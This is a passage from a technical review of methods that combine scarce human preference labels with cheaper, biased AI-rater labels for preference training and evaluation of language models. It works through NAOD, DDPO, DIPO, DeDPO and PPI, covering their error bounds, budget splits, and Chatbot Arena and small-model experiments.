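Du and colleagues therefore estimate the bias on the selected pairs and take its cost into account when selecting them. Statisticians call a quantity such as $a$, which they must estimate but do not need, a nuisance parameter, so the method is called nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD). It minimizes

$$\Phi = \tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}\!\left(G\, I_{\text{eff}}^{-1}\right),$$

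where $I_{\text{eff}}$ now includes the information from the human labels. The inverse of $I_{\text{eff}}$ is the estimation error in each human weight, and the matrix $G$ measures how much an error in each weight would harm the policy. If all the responses that the policy might write to a prompt are equally friendly, for example, a wrong weight on friendliness does no harm and $G$ ignores it. With a single feature, $\Phi$ is simply $G/(2 I_{\text{eff}})$.

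In an example from the paper, one kind of pair has $X = 4$ and $W = 2$, and another has $X = 2$ and $W = -4$. Where preferences are nearly even, an AI label carries information $X^2/4$ if the bias is known, which is 4 for the first kind and 1 for the second. A method that ignores the bias therefore selects only the first kind. But $X$ is twice $W$ on those pairs, so raising $\theta$ by 1 and lowering $a$ by 2 leaves the AI label probabilities unchanged, and the AI labels contribute no information about $\theta$. NAOD takes two thirds of its pairs from the first kind and one third from the second, which gives an effective information of 2.78 per label. With equal numbers of human and AI labels, its policy loss is less than half that of the method that ignores the bias.

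To select $B$ pairs from a large pool, NAOD works as follows:

1. The developer uses past pairs with both human and AI labels to choose the features in $X$ and $W$ and to make first estimates of $\theta$ and $a$.
2. These estimates give the information each candidate pair would add, and the matrix $G$.
3. Each candidate receives a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to $B$. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for such problems, finds the $B$ candidates that would lower $\Phi$ fastest, moves the weights part of the way towards them, and repeats.
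4. The developer keeps the $B$ pairs with the largest weights and swaps pairs in and out as long as this lowers $\Phi$.
5. Only after fixing the selection does the developer collect the AI labels and refit $\theta$ and $a$ on all the new labels.

Du and colleagues also prove that, for a given selection rule and $N$ AI labels, no estimator can guarantee an expected policy loss below about $\Phi/N$ for all parameter values close to the true ones. Their estimator reaches this limit in large samples. So $\Phi$ measures the best achievable loss, and fitting the same labels differently could not make a poor selection as good as the best one. They assume independent labels, a linear reward and a correct $W$.

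### Errors in the learned bias features

In practice, a developer has to learn $W$ from past data. If $m$ past observations were available for this, the expected loss becomes approximately

$$\frac{\Phi}{N} + \frac{R}{m},$$

where $R$ depends on the selected pairs. New AI labels shrink only the first term. NAOD minimizes $\Phi$ and ignores $R$, so it can select pairs on which small errors in $W$ do great damage.

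Du and colleagues produced this reversal in a simulation with 960 human and 960 AI labels. They compared NAOD with the same method without the bias adjustment, and both learned $W$ from past data. NAOD had the higher loss with 240 past observations, was indistinguishable from the other method with 960, and was clearly better with 1,920. A developer with little past data may therefore do better with a simpler selection rule.

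### The Chatbot Arena test

The main test of NAOD used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena that people and 17 AI raters had already labelled. Du and colleagues tried 15 budgets, combining 32 to 512 human labels with 256, 512 or 1,024 AI labels, and repeated everything on 15 random splits of the data. They represented each pair by two human features and two bias features, which they derived from text embeddings. The table shows averages over all raters, budgets and splits.

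| How the AI-labelled pairs were selected | Proxy regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27 |
| Most information about $\theta$ overall (D-optimal design) | 2.45 | 58.19 |
| NAOD's criterion without the bias adjustment | 2.81 | 58.21 |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22 |
| Pairs with the least certain prediction | 13.42 | 57.10 |
| No AI labels, new human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84 |
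| No new labels at all | 8.86 | 57.82 |

NAOD lowered the average regret by 29.1% compared with the same criterion without the adjustment, and by 18.9% compared with D-optimal design.

Regret is the KL-penalized reward that a policy loses by following the fitted reward instead of the correct one. Nobody knows the correct reward for Chatbot Arena users, so Du and colleagues used a reward fitted to a separate set of human labels, which is why the regret is called a "proxy". They calculated it from the two rewards without training a language model, so the 29.1% does not measure an improvement in generated text. On held-out human choices, the gain over the unadjusted criterion was 0.06 percentage points. That difference is statistically significant, but the difference from random selection is not.

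The separate set contained 8,575 comparisons, about 17 times the largest human budget in the test. The researchers also used it to learn the features in $X$ and $W$, and did not count it towards the budgets. A developer starting with only a few hundred human labels would have a much less accurate $W$. The human-only method is also a weak baseline, because it did worse than collecting no labels, and its update had no penalty to keep it stable with as few as 32 labels.

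The gains depended on the overlap between human preferences and rater bias, as the theory predicts. A squared correlation measures this overlap in the worst-affected direction, and equals 0.81 in the earlier example with $C = 0.9$. NAOD lowered the overlap from 0.70 to 0.29 on average. The gains were largest for three raters whose overlap exceeded 0.95 under the unadjusted criterion.

Careful selection was less useful when there were more AI labels. NAOD's regret was 50% below that of the unadjusted criterion with 32 human and 256 AI labels, but only 15% below with 128 human and 1,024 AI labels. With 1,024 AI labels, NAOD had no clear advantage over D-optimal design for any number of human labels tested. Training sets often contain tens of thousands of AI labels, so a developer may gain more from deciding carefully where to use human labels.

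### Splitting a budget between people and the rater

Du and colleagues take the numbers of human and AI labels as given, but their information formula can also help choose how many of each to collect. Human labels do not depend on $a$, so their information adds to the effective information from the AI labels.

Suppose people care about correctness and possibly about length. The AI rater may be biased by length and by a confident tone, and tone has a correlation of 0.9 with correctness. All other pairs of features are uncorrelated. If one human label carries 1 unit of information about the weight on each human feature, an AI label carries 0.19 units about the weight on correctness, as in the earlier calculation. It carries none about the human weight on length, because length is also a bias feature. Together, $n$ human labels and $N$ AI labels carry $n + 0.19N$ units for correctness and $n$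 for length.

Let a human label cost \$1, an AI label 1 cent, and the budget be \$1,000. If errors in the two weights matter equally, the developer should minimize

$$\frac{1}{n + 0.19N} + \frac{1}{n} \qquad \text{with} \qquad n + 0.01N = 1{,}000.$$

Substituting $N = 100(1{,}000 - n)$ and setting the slope to zero gives $n \approx 854$.

| Spent on human labels | AI labels | Information on correctness | Information on length | Total error variance, compared with human labels only |
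|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| \$850 | 15,000 | 3,700 | 850 | 72% |
| \$500 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 105% |
| \$100 | 90,000 | 17,200 | 100 | 503% |

The best split spends 85% of the budget on human labels, even though each costs a hundred times as much as an AI label. Beyond about 15,000 AI labels, buying more improves the estimate for correctness, which is already good, and leaves less money for the estimate for length, which requires human labels. If errors about correctness mattered nine times as much as errors about length, the human share would fall to about 62%. Human labels are most useful on pairs that differ in length, since the AI labels already cover correctness.

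The calculation depends on choosing $W$ correctly. If the developer left length out of the bias features, each AI label would be treated as fully informative about length, and spending all \$1,000 on AI labels would appear optimal. The fitted reward would then contain the rater's whole length bias, with a very small standard error. It is therefore sensible to hold out some human labels on randomly chosen pairs and check the model's predictions against them.

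### Choosing pairs while labels arrive

A developer can also use early human labels to choose which pairs people label next. If the joint model is correct, selecting pairs by their features does not bias the fit. Residual correction has no such model, so it needs weights to correct for the selection.

Suppose a pool is half coding pairs, on which the rater's figure is 10 points too high, and half chat pairs, on which it is 40 points too high. The rater's average error over the whole pool is 25 points. The developer notices that the error is larger on chat pairs and takes two thirds of the human labels from them. The unweighted average error among the labelled pairs is then 30 points, so the correction would subtract 5 points too much.

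Sargent and colleagues solve this problem for ranking models by dividing each human label's contribution by the probability of selecting that comparison. For a pool of $M$ pairs, let $e_i$ be the rater's error on pair $i$ and $\pi_t(i)$ the probability of choosing that pair in round $t$. The expected weighted error in each round is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_t(i) \cdot \frac{e_i}{M\, \pi_t(i)} = \frac1M \sum_{i=1}^{M} e_i.$$

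The selection probabilities cancel, so every round gives the right answer on average, no matter how earlier labels influenced which pairs were chosen. In the example, coding pairs have a weight of 1.5 and chat pairs 0.75, which restores the average of 25 points. If the rater's errors all favour the long answer, sampling more chat pairs also lowers the variance by 13% compared with choosing pairs uniformly. Frauen and colleagues likewise derive selection probabilities that make confidence intervals as narrow as possible for a fixed budget.

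The developer has to record the probability of selecting each pair before seeing its label, and every pair needs some chance of selection. If people label only the pairs on which the rater is uncertain, as is common in active learning, the correction will miss pairs on which the rater is confidently wrong, and no weight can make up for their absence. Choosing a fifth of the labelled pairs uniformly at random and the rest adaptively avoids this and keeps every weight at or below 5.

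The random share should not fall to zero as labels accumulate. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the probability of selecting some comparison goes to zero, its human win rate can no longer be estimated at the usual rate, where four times as many labels halve the standard error. For example, if the probability in round $t$ is $1/\sqrt t$, people judge that comparison about 200 times in 10,000 rounds and 400 times in 40,000, so quadrupling the rounds only doubles its labels. An AI rater cannot remove this limit unless it predicts every individual human verdict, which is impossible when people disagree.

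A good rater allows a lower minimum probability. In the earlier simple case with unlimited AI labels, a rater that agrees with people on 80% of pairs cuts the variance to 64% of its human-only value, so a minimum probability of 10% could fall to about 6.4% with the same precision. As the data arrive, Sargent and colleagues estimate how far the minimum can fall and use this to avoid expensive comparisons, which saved up to 53% of the cost in their synthetic experiments.

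## What the guarantees promise and how many human labels they save

Xia et al. and Pham et al. prove upper bounds on the error that remains after training with DDPO, DIPO and DeDPO. The bounds show which errors shrink as a developer adds AI labels and which shrink only with more human labels. The bounds do not establish whether adding AI labels is better than using the human labels alone.

### The DDPO bound

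For DDPO, the suboptimality gap is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\beta\,\epsilon}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\;\|\hat w - w\|\right].$$

Here $v$ is the VC index of the policy class, a measure of how many patterns of preference it can fit. The disagreement rate $\nu$ is the chance that the human and AI labels on a pair differ, $\|\hat w - w\|$ is the root-mean-square error of the estimated weights, and $\epsilon$ is the lower limit on weights and reference probabilities.

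The term with $N$ is the sampling noise in the AI-labelled loss, and the term with $n$ is the noise in the correction. Each human-labelled pair contributes $(Z - \hat Z)\cdot m$ to the correction, and that amount is zero when the two labels agree. The average square of this contribution is therefore at most $\nu$ times the largest squared margin, which explains the factor $\sqrt\nu$. The weight error disappears if the same known model wrote all the responses. The rater's bias has no term of its own because the correction removes it on average.

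With $n = 1{,}000$ human labels and $\nu = 0.2$, the human-label term $\sqrt{\nu/n}$ is 0.014. The AI-label term $\sqrt{1/N}$ is 0.011 with $N = 9{,}000$ AI labels and 0.003 with 90,000. Once $N$ exceeds $n/\nu$, which is 5,000 here, most of the remaining noise comes from the human labels, and more AI labels improve the bound only slightly.

Xia and colleagues interpret $\nu$ as a gain in effective sample size. Human labels alone give an error of order $\sqrt{v/n}$, and adding an accurate rater lowers this to $\sqrt{v\nu/n}$. (The robust DPO theorem of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues gives the same $1/\sqrt n$ rate for human labels alone when the flip rate is zero.) On this reading, 1,000 human labels at $\nu = 0.2$ give the same error as 5,000 human labels alone. But both expressions omit constant factors, and including them changes the conclusion.

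### What the disagreement rate measures

Even an unbiased rater can have a high $\nu$. In the earlier example where people and the rater both pick the first response 70% of the time, their labels differ on 42% of draws. In general, on a given pair,

$$\nu = (\tilde g - g)^2 + g(1-g) + \tilde g(1-\tilde g).$$

The disagreement rate is therefore the sum of the squared bias, the disagreement among people, and the rater's randomness. The table shows four raters on a pair with $g = 0.7$.

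| Rater picks the first response | Squared bias | Human noise | Rater noise | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 70% (unbiased) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The most biased rater has the lowest $\nu$ and therefore the tightest bound. Xia and colleagues call their assumption about $\nu$ mild for a rater fine-tuned on good human data. However, if the rater gives single verdicts, fine-tuning cannot bring $\nu$ below 0.30 on this pair, because three in ten people prefer the other response.

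The rater's noise can be large. In their work on when a rater can be debiased, Xu and colleagues found that their rater's preference probability was between 0.2 and 0.8 on 43% of pairs. If the rater draws its verdicts at random from these probabilities, the draw adds at least 0.16 to $\nu$ on each of those pairs. Recording the probability instead of a verdict avoids this added noise.

A developer can separate bias from noise by collecting repeated labels. Two independent human labels of the same pair disagree with probability $2g(1-g)$, and two independent verdicts from the rater disagree with probability $2\tilde g(1-\tilde g)$. The average squared bias is therefore $\nu$ minus half the sum of these two rates. If the rater disagrees with people on 25% of pairs, people disagree with each other on 25%, and the rater's own repeated verdicts disagree on 10%, the average squared bias is $0.25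 - 0.175 = 0.075$. The typical bias is then about 27 percentage points, even though the rater agrees with people as often as they agree with each other.

The gain at $\nu = 0.2$ is closer to the factor of 1.25 calculated earlier for the untuned correction at 80% agreement than to fivefold. The fivefold figure comes from comparing $\nu$ with 1, but the variance of a human label is at most 0.25. If the policy fits human preferences correctly, even the smaller gain disappears.

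### The DeDPO bound

Pham and colleagues bound the difference between the learned margins $\hat m$ and the best margins $m^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat m - m^*)^2\big] \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{n+N}\right) + O\!\left(\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde g - g)^4\big]\right).$$

The error bound includes the fourth power of the rater's error, so a rater that is wrong by 0.2 on every pair adds only 0.0016, before constants. If the rater improves with more data, its error has to shrink only as fast as the fourth root of the sample size grows. A pretrained rater's error doesn't shrink, so its bound, read literally, never reaches zero.

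The proof gives a better result. The rater's error enters only through

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde g - g)\,(\hat\gamma - \gamma)\,(\hat m - m^*)\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight that makes up for the pairs without human labels and $\hat\gamma$ is the developer's estimate of it. If the developer chooses the pairs for human labelling at random, $\gamma$ is known and the product is zero, however inaccurate the rater is. The fourth-power term matters only when the developer has to estimate the chance that a pair received a human label.

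The other term, $1/(n+N)$, is too small if the number of human labels stays fixed. With 100 human labels and unlimited AI labels, it would go to zero, which would imply that a developer could learn human preferences exactly from 100 votes and a rater that guesses at random. The formula omits the growing variance of the corrected labels. The correction multiplies disagreements by $(n+N)/n$, so when human labels are a small share of the data, a corrected label has a variance of about $\nu(n+N)/n$. Averaging over $n + N$ pairs then leaves a variance of about $\nu/n$, as in DDPO. The stated rate is correct when human labels remain a fixed share of the data, such as the 25% in Pham and colleagues' experiments.

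### The DIPO bound

DIPO's theorem bounds the difference in win rate between the best policy and the learned one:

$$p(\pi^*) - p(\hat\pi) = O\!\left(\beta + \sqrt{v\left(\tfrac1n + \tfrac1N\right)} + v\left(\tfrac1n + \tfrac1N\right) + e_\pi\, e_g\right).$$

As before, $e_g$ is the error in the rater's preference probabilities and $e_\pi$ is the error in the estimated $\pi_{\text{old}}$. If the developer knows $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the last term is zero.

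The disagreement rate $\nu$ does not appear in this bound. With unlimited AI labels, the main sampling term becomes $\sqrt{v/n}$, the same order as for human labels alone, so the theorem does not show that AI labels make human labels more valuable. DIPO's efficiency claim is about the constant factor, and it requires a rater whose error vanishes.

In the analysis by Xia and colleagues, the DDPO bound gets worse when the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is small, and the DIPO bound gets worse when it is large. DDPO is affected because a small $\beta$ turns small reward errors into large changes in the policy. DIPO is affected because $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest win rate when there is no penalty, and a large penalty keeps the learned policy away from it.

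The $O(\beta)$ term contains another large constant. The learned policy maximizes the estimated win rate minus the penalty, so the penalty can lower the win rate by at most $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi^*$ from the reference policy. If $\pi^*$ always writes a response to which the reference policy gives a log-probability of −200, that divergence is 200. At $\beta = 0.1$ the bound is then 20, although win rates cannot differ by more than 1. Lowering $\beta$ reduces this term but lets the policy move further from the reference, which makes the density ratios larger.

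### Which assumptions hold for language models

| | DDPO | DeDPO | DIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | Shortfall in human reward | Squared error of the margins | Shortfall in win rate |
| Preferences and policy | Bradley-Terry holds, and the policy class can represent the reward | Every margin lies between −M and M | The policy class contains the best policy |
| Ratios | Weights and reference probabilities stay above ε | Labelling rate is known, or estimated at least as accurately as the preferences | Density ratios lie between ε and 1/ε |
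| Policy complexity | Finite VC index | Finite VC index | Finite VC index |
| Rater | Disagrees with people at rate ν | Did not learn from the policy's training labels | Error approaches zero |

The easiest assumption to satisfy is that the rater is independent of the human labels, because a developer can keep those labels away from the rater. The assumption that the reward is realizable is more doubtful, since some patterns of human preference don't fit any Bradley-Terry reward. The limits on ratios are unrealistic for long texts unless the responses come from nearly identical models. DDPO also requires a lower limit on reference probabilities, even when all the weights are 1.

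The VC index $v$ of a standard neural network is typically at least comparable to its number of parameters. Xia and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so even with $n = 100{,}000$ human labels, $\sqrt{v/n}$ would be about 120, which is useless as an error bound for a win rate that cannot exceed 1. Fine-tuning probably explores only a small part of what the network could represent, but the theorems do not measure how small. Their formulas show how the error changes with more labels if the effective complexity stays fixed, but a developer cannot use them to work out how many labels are enough.

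The proofs also assume that human labels are independent, an assumption Xia and colleagues would like to relax in future work. Suppose 20 annotators each label 50 pairs, and the errors of any two labels from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the average over all 1,000 labels is then $1 + 49 \times 0.05 = 3.45$ times as large as it would be with independent labels, so the average is only as precise as one from about 290 independent labels.

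### When AI labels add nothing

A short derivation, which is not a theorem from these papers, shows how little AI labels can add in large samples. It makes three assumptions:

- The Bradley-Terry model is correct and the policy can represent it, so the human preference probability is $g_\theta$ for some parameters $\theta$.
- The rater's bias is unrestricted, so $\tilde g$ can be any function of the prompt and responses, whatever $\theta$ is.
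- The human and AI labels on a pair are independent once the text of the pair is known.

Let $P(x, y_1, y_2)$ be the probability of drawing a particular pair. The probability of a human-labelled pair with both of its labels is

$$P(x, y_1, y_2)\;\cdot\; g_\theta^{Z}(1-g_\theta)^{1-Z}\;\cdot\;\tilde g^{\hat Z}(1-\tilde g)^{1-\hat Z}.$$

A pair with only an AI label has the same expression without the middle factor, which is the only place the parameters $\theta$ appear. The AI labels carry information about $\tilde g$, but $\tilde g$ could be anything for any given $\theta$, so they carry no information about $\theta$. In large samples, therefore, no well-behaved method can estimate $\theta$ more precisely than DPO on the human labels alone.

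The independence assumption is usually reasonable. The rater reads the same text as the annotator, but it has no information about how that particular person will vote.

The tuning weight $\lambda$ leads to the same conclusion. At the correct parameters, the human-label gradient on a pair is proportional to $g - Z$, which averages zero on every pair, so it is uncorrelated with the AI-label gradient and the best $\lambda$ is 0. DDPO uses a weight of 1, which can make training worse. For example, suppose the policy gives one kind of pair its own margin and $g = 0.7$ there. With human labels alone, the fitted probability has a variance of $0.21/n$. Adding unlimited single verdicts from an unbiased rater raises it to $0.42/n$, so the same precision takes twice as many human labels. If the rater reports its exact probabilities instead, the variance stays at $0.21/n$.

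This agrees with a standard result in semi-supervised inference, the branch of statistics that studies how inputs without outcomes can improve estimates made from inputs with outcomes. Extra inputs only show how the inputs are distributed. In large samples, they can improve a regression model's estimated coefficients only if the model is wrong, because the best-fitting coefficients then depend on that distribution. An AI label with unrestricted bias is in effect one more feature computed from the input, with noise added.

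It also agrees with Du and colleagues' joint model, in which AI labels did not help once the bias features could reproduce every human preference.

### Where savings can still come from

The derivation seems to contradict the earlier example, in which a calibrated rater made each human label worth 1.56 uncorrected ones. That example estimated one overall average, with $g$ equal to 0.8 on half the pairs and 0.2 on the other half. A human label had a variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 came from the difference between the halves and 0.16 from disagreement among people. The rater could predict the difference between the halves, so the correction removed the 0.09 and left 0.16, which gives $0.25/0.16 = 1.56$.

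A policy that gives all these pairs the same margin benefits in the same way. A policy that can tell the two halves apart already accounts for the difference between them, so the noise from human labels alone is 0.16 and the rater cannot reduce it. AI labels can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed when the policy is misspecified, meaning it cannot represent how preferences vary.

Large language models can represent a wide range of functions, so this gain may be small. In the earlier case of three responses, the preference probabilities were 0.8 for A over B, 0.8 for B over C and 0.85 for A over C, which no reward can reproduce. If the three comparisons are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives 0.75, 0.75 and 0.90. The misfit of 0.05 on each pair accounts for less than 2% of the gradient's variance, so even an AI rater that knew the human probabilities exactly would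 make each human label worth less than 1.02 labels used without the rater.

AI labels have more potential to reduce the need for human labels when the human sample is small. A policy may be able to distinguish many kinds of pair but have too few human labels to learn the differences. If training stops early or a penalty keeps the margins similar, the policy behaves like a misspecified one, and a rater whose preferences resemble people's can supply some of the missing detail. A developer who saw no connection between the rater's preferences and people's would learn nothing about people from AI labels, however few human labels there were.

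AI labels can replace some human labels if the developer knows that the AI rater's bias is small. By the earlier comparison of bias with sampling error, a rater whose bias is at most 5 percentage points is at least as accurate as 100 human labels on pairs where people are evenly divided. Such a rater helps a developer who has 20 human labels on such pairs, but not one who has 1,000.

The largest savings come from assuming that the bias is simple. Suppose the reward has 100 equally informative, uncorrelated features, and the AI rater is biased on only two of them. Unlimited AI labels then determine the other 98 weights, so the developer needs human labels to estimate only two. The expected loss from estimation error is proportional to the number of weights estimated from human labels, so the developer needs about a fiftieth as many human labels to reach the same expected loss. But the developer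 still needs human labels to check that the rater is unbiased on the other 98 features.

### A factor-of-two limit for evaluation

For the evaluation of finished models, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that correction often saves no more than half the human labels. They consider a model whose answers each receive a human score of 0 or 1. The aim is to estimate its average score $b$, such as its accuracy on a test, from a few human scores and many AI ones. Their result applies under these conditions:

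- The AI rater's scores are also 0 or 1.
- The developer chooses the human-scored answers uniformly at random.
- The estimate is unbiased, whatever errors the rater makes.
- The method uses only the scores and ignores the prompts.

Under these conditions, no method is more precise than PPI with the best $\lambda$, and each human label is worth at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ human labels used without AI scores, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and AI scores. If the rater also agrees with the human scores at least half the time, but at a rate no higher than the model's true score $b$, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so each human label is worth at most 2 labels used alone, however many AI scores the developer adds. Dorner and colleagues apply this to frontier models, which may be better at a task than any available rater.

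The saving depends on which mistakes the rater makes, as well as how often it agrees with the human labels. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and the rater agrees with the human labels 80% of the time. If all the rater's mistakes are correct answers marked wrong, each human label is worth up to 1.6 labels used without the rater's scores. If half the mistakes are wrong answers marked correct, each is worth up to 1.16. If the rater marks every answer correct, its scores save no human labels.

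Even an unbiased rater can be useless. Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the rater marks a random 90% of the answers correct. The rater gets the average right and agrees with the human scores 82% of the time, but $\rho$ is zero. As Dorner and colleagues explain, the developer doesn't know the bias is zero, so has to estimate it from human labels, which is as hard as estimating the model's score directly.

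Raters that report probabilities do somewhat better, but a similar limit applies to PPI. If the recalibrated rater makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the maximum worth rises from 2 to 4.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the most a human label could be worth on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the worth stayed below 2 except when the strongest raters judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare pairs of chatbot responses, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. When Llama-3.1-405B reported probabilities on MMLU, the worth slightly exceeded 2 for Llama-3-70B, which is 5% less accurate, and stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. The earlier studies they review rarely found gains above 50%. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the rater compares with the evaluated model.

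They also say that savings can be larger if judging an answer is much easier than producing one, or if there is plenty of data to train a specialized rater. Sampling separately from different groups of prompts can help too, although in their tests it rarely gave more than a factor of two improvement over the same sampling without AI scores.

A developer can also drop the requirement that the estimate be unbiased for every possible rater. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the rater's true- and false-positive rates into a constrained maximum likelihood estimate. If the developer knew these rates exactly, unlimited AI scores would determine the model's score without any human labels. Suppose a rater marks 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong answers correctly, but the developer knows each rate only to within 2 points. For a model with a true score of 80%, unlimited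 AI scores then narrow the estimate only to between 77% and 83%. Narrowing it further requires better information about the rater, which usually means more human labels.

### From evaluation to training

The factor of two does not directly apply to preference labels. In a comparison, the model's score $b$ is its win rate, which is often near 50%, while AI raters may agree with people on 70 or 80% of pairs. The condition that agreement is no higher than the score then fails. In the balanced case described earlier, where $\rho = 2A - 1$, the factor exceeds two only if agreement $A$ is above about 85%.

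Disagreement among people sets a separate limit. If two annotators agree on a share $C$ of pairs and each position wins half the time, the average human noise is $(1-C)/2$. Even a rater that reports every human preference probability exactly makes a human label worth only

$$\frac{0.25}{(1-C)/2} = \frac{1}{2(1-C)}.$$

At 75% agreement between annotators, close to the estimate cited earlier for summaries, this limit is 2. It is 1.4 at 65% agreement and 5 at 90%. The limit applies to an overall average such as a win rate, and a better rater cannot raise it.

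A training gradient is also an average over pairs, so the formula $1/(1-\rho^2)$ applies to each parameter separately when the developer tunes $\lambda$ for that parameter and AI labels are unlimited. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the parameter's human-label and AI-label gradients. If the policy fits human preferences correctly, $\rho$ is zero and the AI labels save no human labels. If the policy cannot represent some differences between pairs, the AI labels can save more, in principle over half of the human labels. Dorner and colleagues' proof that no other unbiased method does better covers only binary scores, so it does not extend to gradients.

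Training also has a different aim from evaluation. An evaluator may need an unbiased estimate to rank two models whose scores differ by 1 percentage point, whereas a developer may accept a slightly biased policy if it produces better responses on average. The limits for unbiased estimates do not apply to methods like *ABC-Align*, which deliberately accepts some bias to reduce noise.

The evaluation result applies most directly to DIPO, which maximizes an estimated win rate. Suppose the policy wins 90% of its comparisons with the reference policy, and the developer collects human labels on a random sample of those comparisons. If the rater agrees with people on 80% of them, the theorem's conditions hold, and each human label combined with the rater's labels is worth at most about 1.35 human labels used alone. DIPO instead reuses human labels collected on older responses and weights them unevenly,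 which reduces their value further.

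## What the experiments show

Xia and colleagues tested DDPO and DIPO on small language models, and Pham and colleagues tested DeDPO on image generators. The corrected losses nearly always beat simply pooling human and AI labels, but the evidence that they beat the human-only baseline is much weaker.

### DDPO with randomly flipped labels

The main DDPO tests use randomly flipped labels in place of an AI rater's. Xia and colleagues took datasets with a label on every pair, flipped 40% of the labels, and restored the correct label on a random 20% of the pairs, which left about 68% of the labels correct. They then trained three policies from the same fine-tuned model: one with ordinary DPO on these mixed labels, one with DDPO on the same data, and one, called the oracle, with DPO on the original labels.

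In the sentiment task, a 125-million-parameter model continued film reviews in a positive tone. GPT-4o-mini supplied the original labels, and a sentiment classifier scored the results. In the other two tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model summarized forum posts or answered user queries. People supplied the original labels for these tasks, and GPT-4o-mini compared the outputs with reference responses from the dataset.

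| Win rate (%) | Before preference training | DPO, mixed labels | DDPO | DPO, all labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | – | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries, temperature 0.1 | 47.8 | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Summaries, temperature 1.0 | 30.2 | 45.5 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.1 | 44.0 | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.7 | 49.5 | 59.0 | 68.7 | 68.5 |

DDPO beat mixed-label DPO by 9 to 18 percentage points. In two rows of the results table, it also scored slightly above the oracle, which had better labels. The paper's main text doesn't report how much scores varied across training runs, so those two differences may be due to chance.

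The main text also has no human-only baseline, a serious omission for this design. Of every 100 pairs, 20 have a correct label and 80 have a label with a 40% chance of being wrong. One correct label is worth about 25 labels at that flip rate, so the 80 are worth about 3 correct ones, and nearly all the usable information is in the other 20. If DDPO comes close to a model trained on 100 correct labels, the most plausible reason is that 20 were almost enough for these tasks.

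DDPO may even use those 20 labels less efficiently than DPO would. If there are four AI labels for every human label, and AI and human labels agree 60% of the time, the earlier variance formula puts the variance of a corrected simple average at about $0.46/n$, compared with $0.25/n$ for human labels alone. Each human label is then worth about 0.54 of one used without AI labels.

Xia and colleagues also kept the default settings throughout, which handicapped mixed-label DPO. Lowering $\beta$ is an easy change that would partly offset the random flips. Some of DDPO's advantage may simply come from pushing harder on pairs where the two labels conflict.

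Robust DPO would have been a stronger baseline, because it needs the flip rate as an input and the researchers knew it. In the earlier sentiment test at the same flip rate, robust DPO performed as well as DPO trained on clean labels.

Randomly flipping labels is a poor model of a rater's bias because it adds no false preference. The resulting labels also contain information that no real rater has, since each starts as a copy of one person's vote. Where people are evenly split, a rater cannot know how a particular annotator voted, but a label with a 40% chance of being flipped still matches that vote 60% of the time.

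### A weak AI rater instead of flips

One DDPO experiment used a real AI rater. The fine-tuned dialogue model wrote the pairs, Qwen3-30B-A3B stood in for the human labeler, and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave the AI labels. The two labelers agreed on 62.4% of pairs. At temperature 0.1, mixed-label DPO won 72.3% of comparisons, DDPO 79.1% and the oracle 83.7%. At temperature 0.7, the figures were 74.5%, 79.8% and 84.5%.

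The agreement rate is almost the same as with 40% flips, but the correction achieved less. At temperature 0.1, DDPO closed 60% of the gap between mixed-label DPO and the oracle, compared with 92% in the dialogue test with flipped labels. The comparison is rough because the two tests also differ in their labels and judge, but it suggests that tests with random flips overstate how well the correction works with a real rater.

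Qwen3-30B-A3B also judged the finished responses, so any bias in its labels counted as quality in the evaluation. The experiment shows that DDPO can move a policy from one AI model's preferences towards another's, but not whether people would notice an improvement.

### DIPO and the simpler Sampled IPO

Xia and colleagues compared DIPO with ordinary IPO on mixed labels, with an oracle, and with DIPO+, which gives the human labels extra weight. They also ran Sampled IPO, the uncorrected offline squared loss described earlier. The last two rows of the table use a real AI rater instead of flipped labels.

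| Win rate (%) | IPO, mixed labels | Sampled IPO | DIPO | DIPO+ | IPO, all labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 79.9 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 96.4 |
| Summaries, temperature 0.1 | 66.2 | 73.1 | 71.7 | 77.6 | 85.3 |
| Summaries, temperature 1.0 | 54.7 | 61.5 | 60.0 | 68.1 | 83.9 |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.1 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.3 | 60.5 | 64.8 |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.7 | 57.4 | 60.0 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 69.2 |
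| Summaries, AI rater, temperature 0.1 | 77.6 | 76.7 | 79.0 | 82.4 | 84.3 |
| Summaries, AI rater, temperature 1.0 | 65.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 73.1 | 82.7 |

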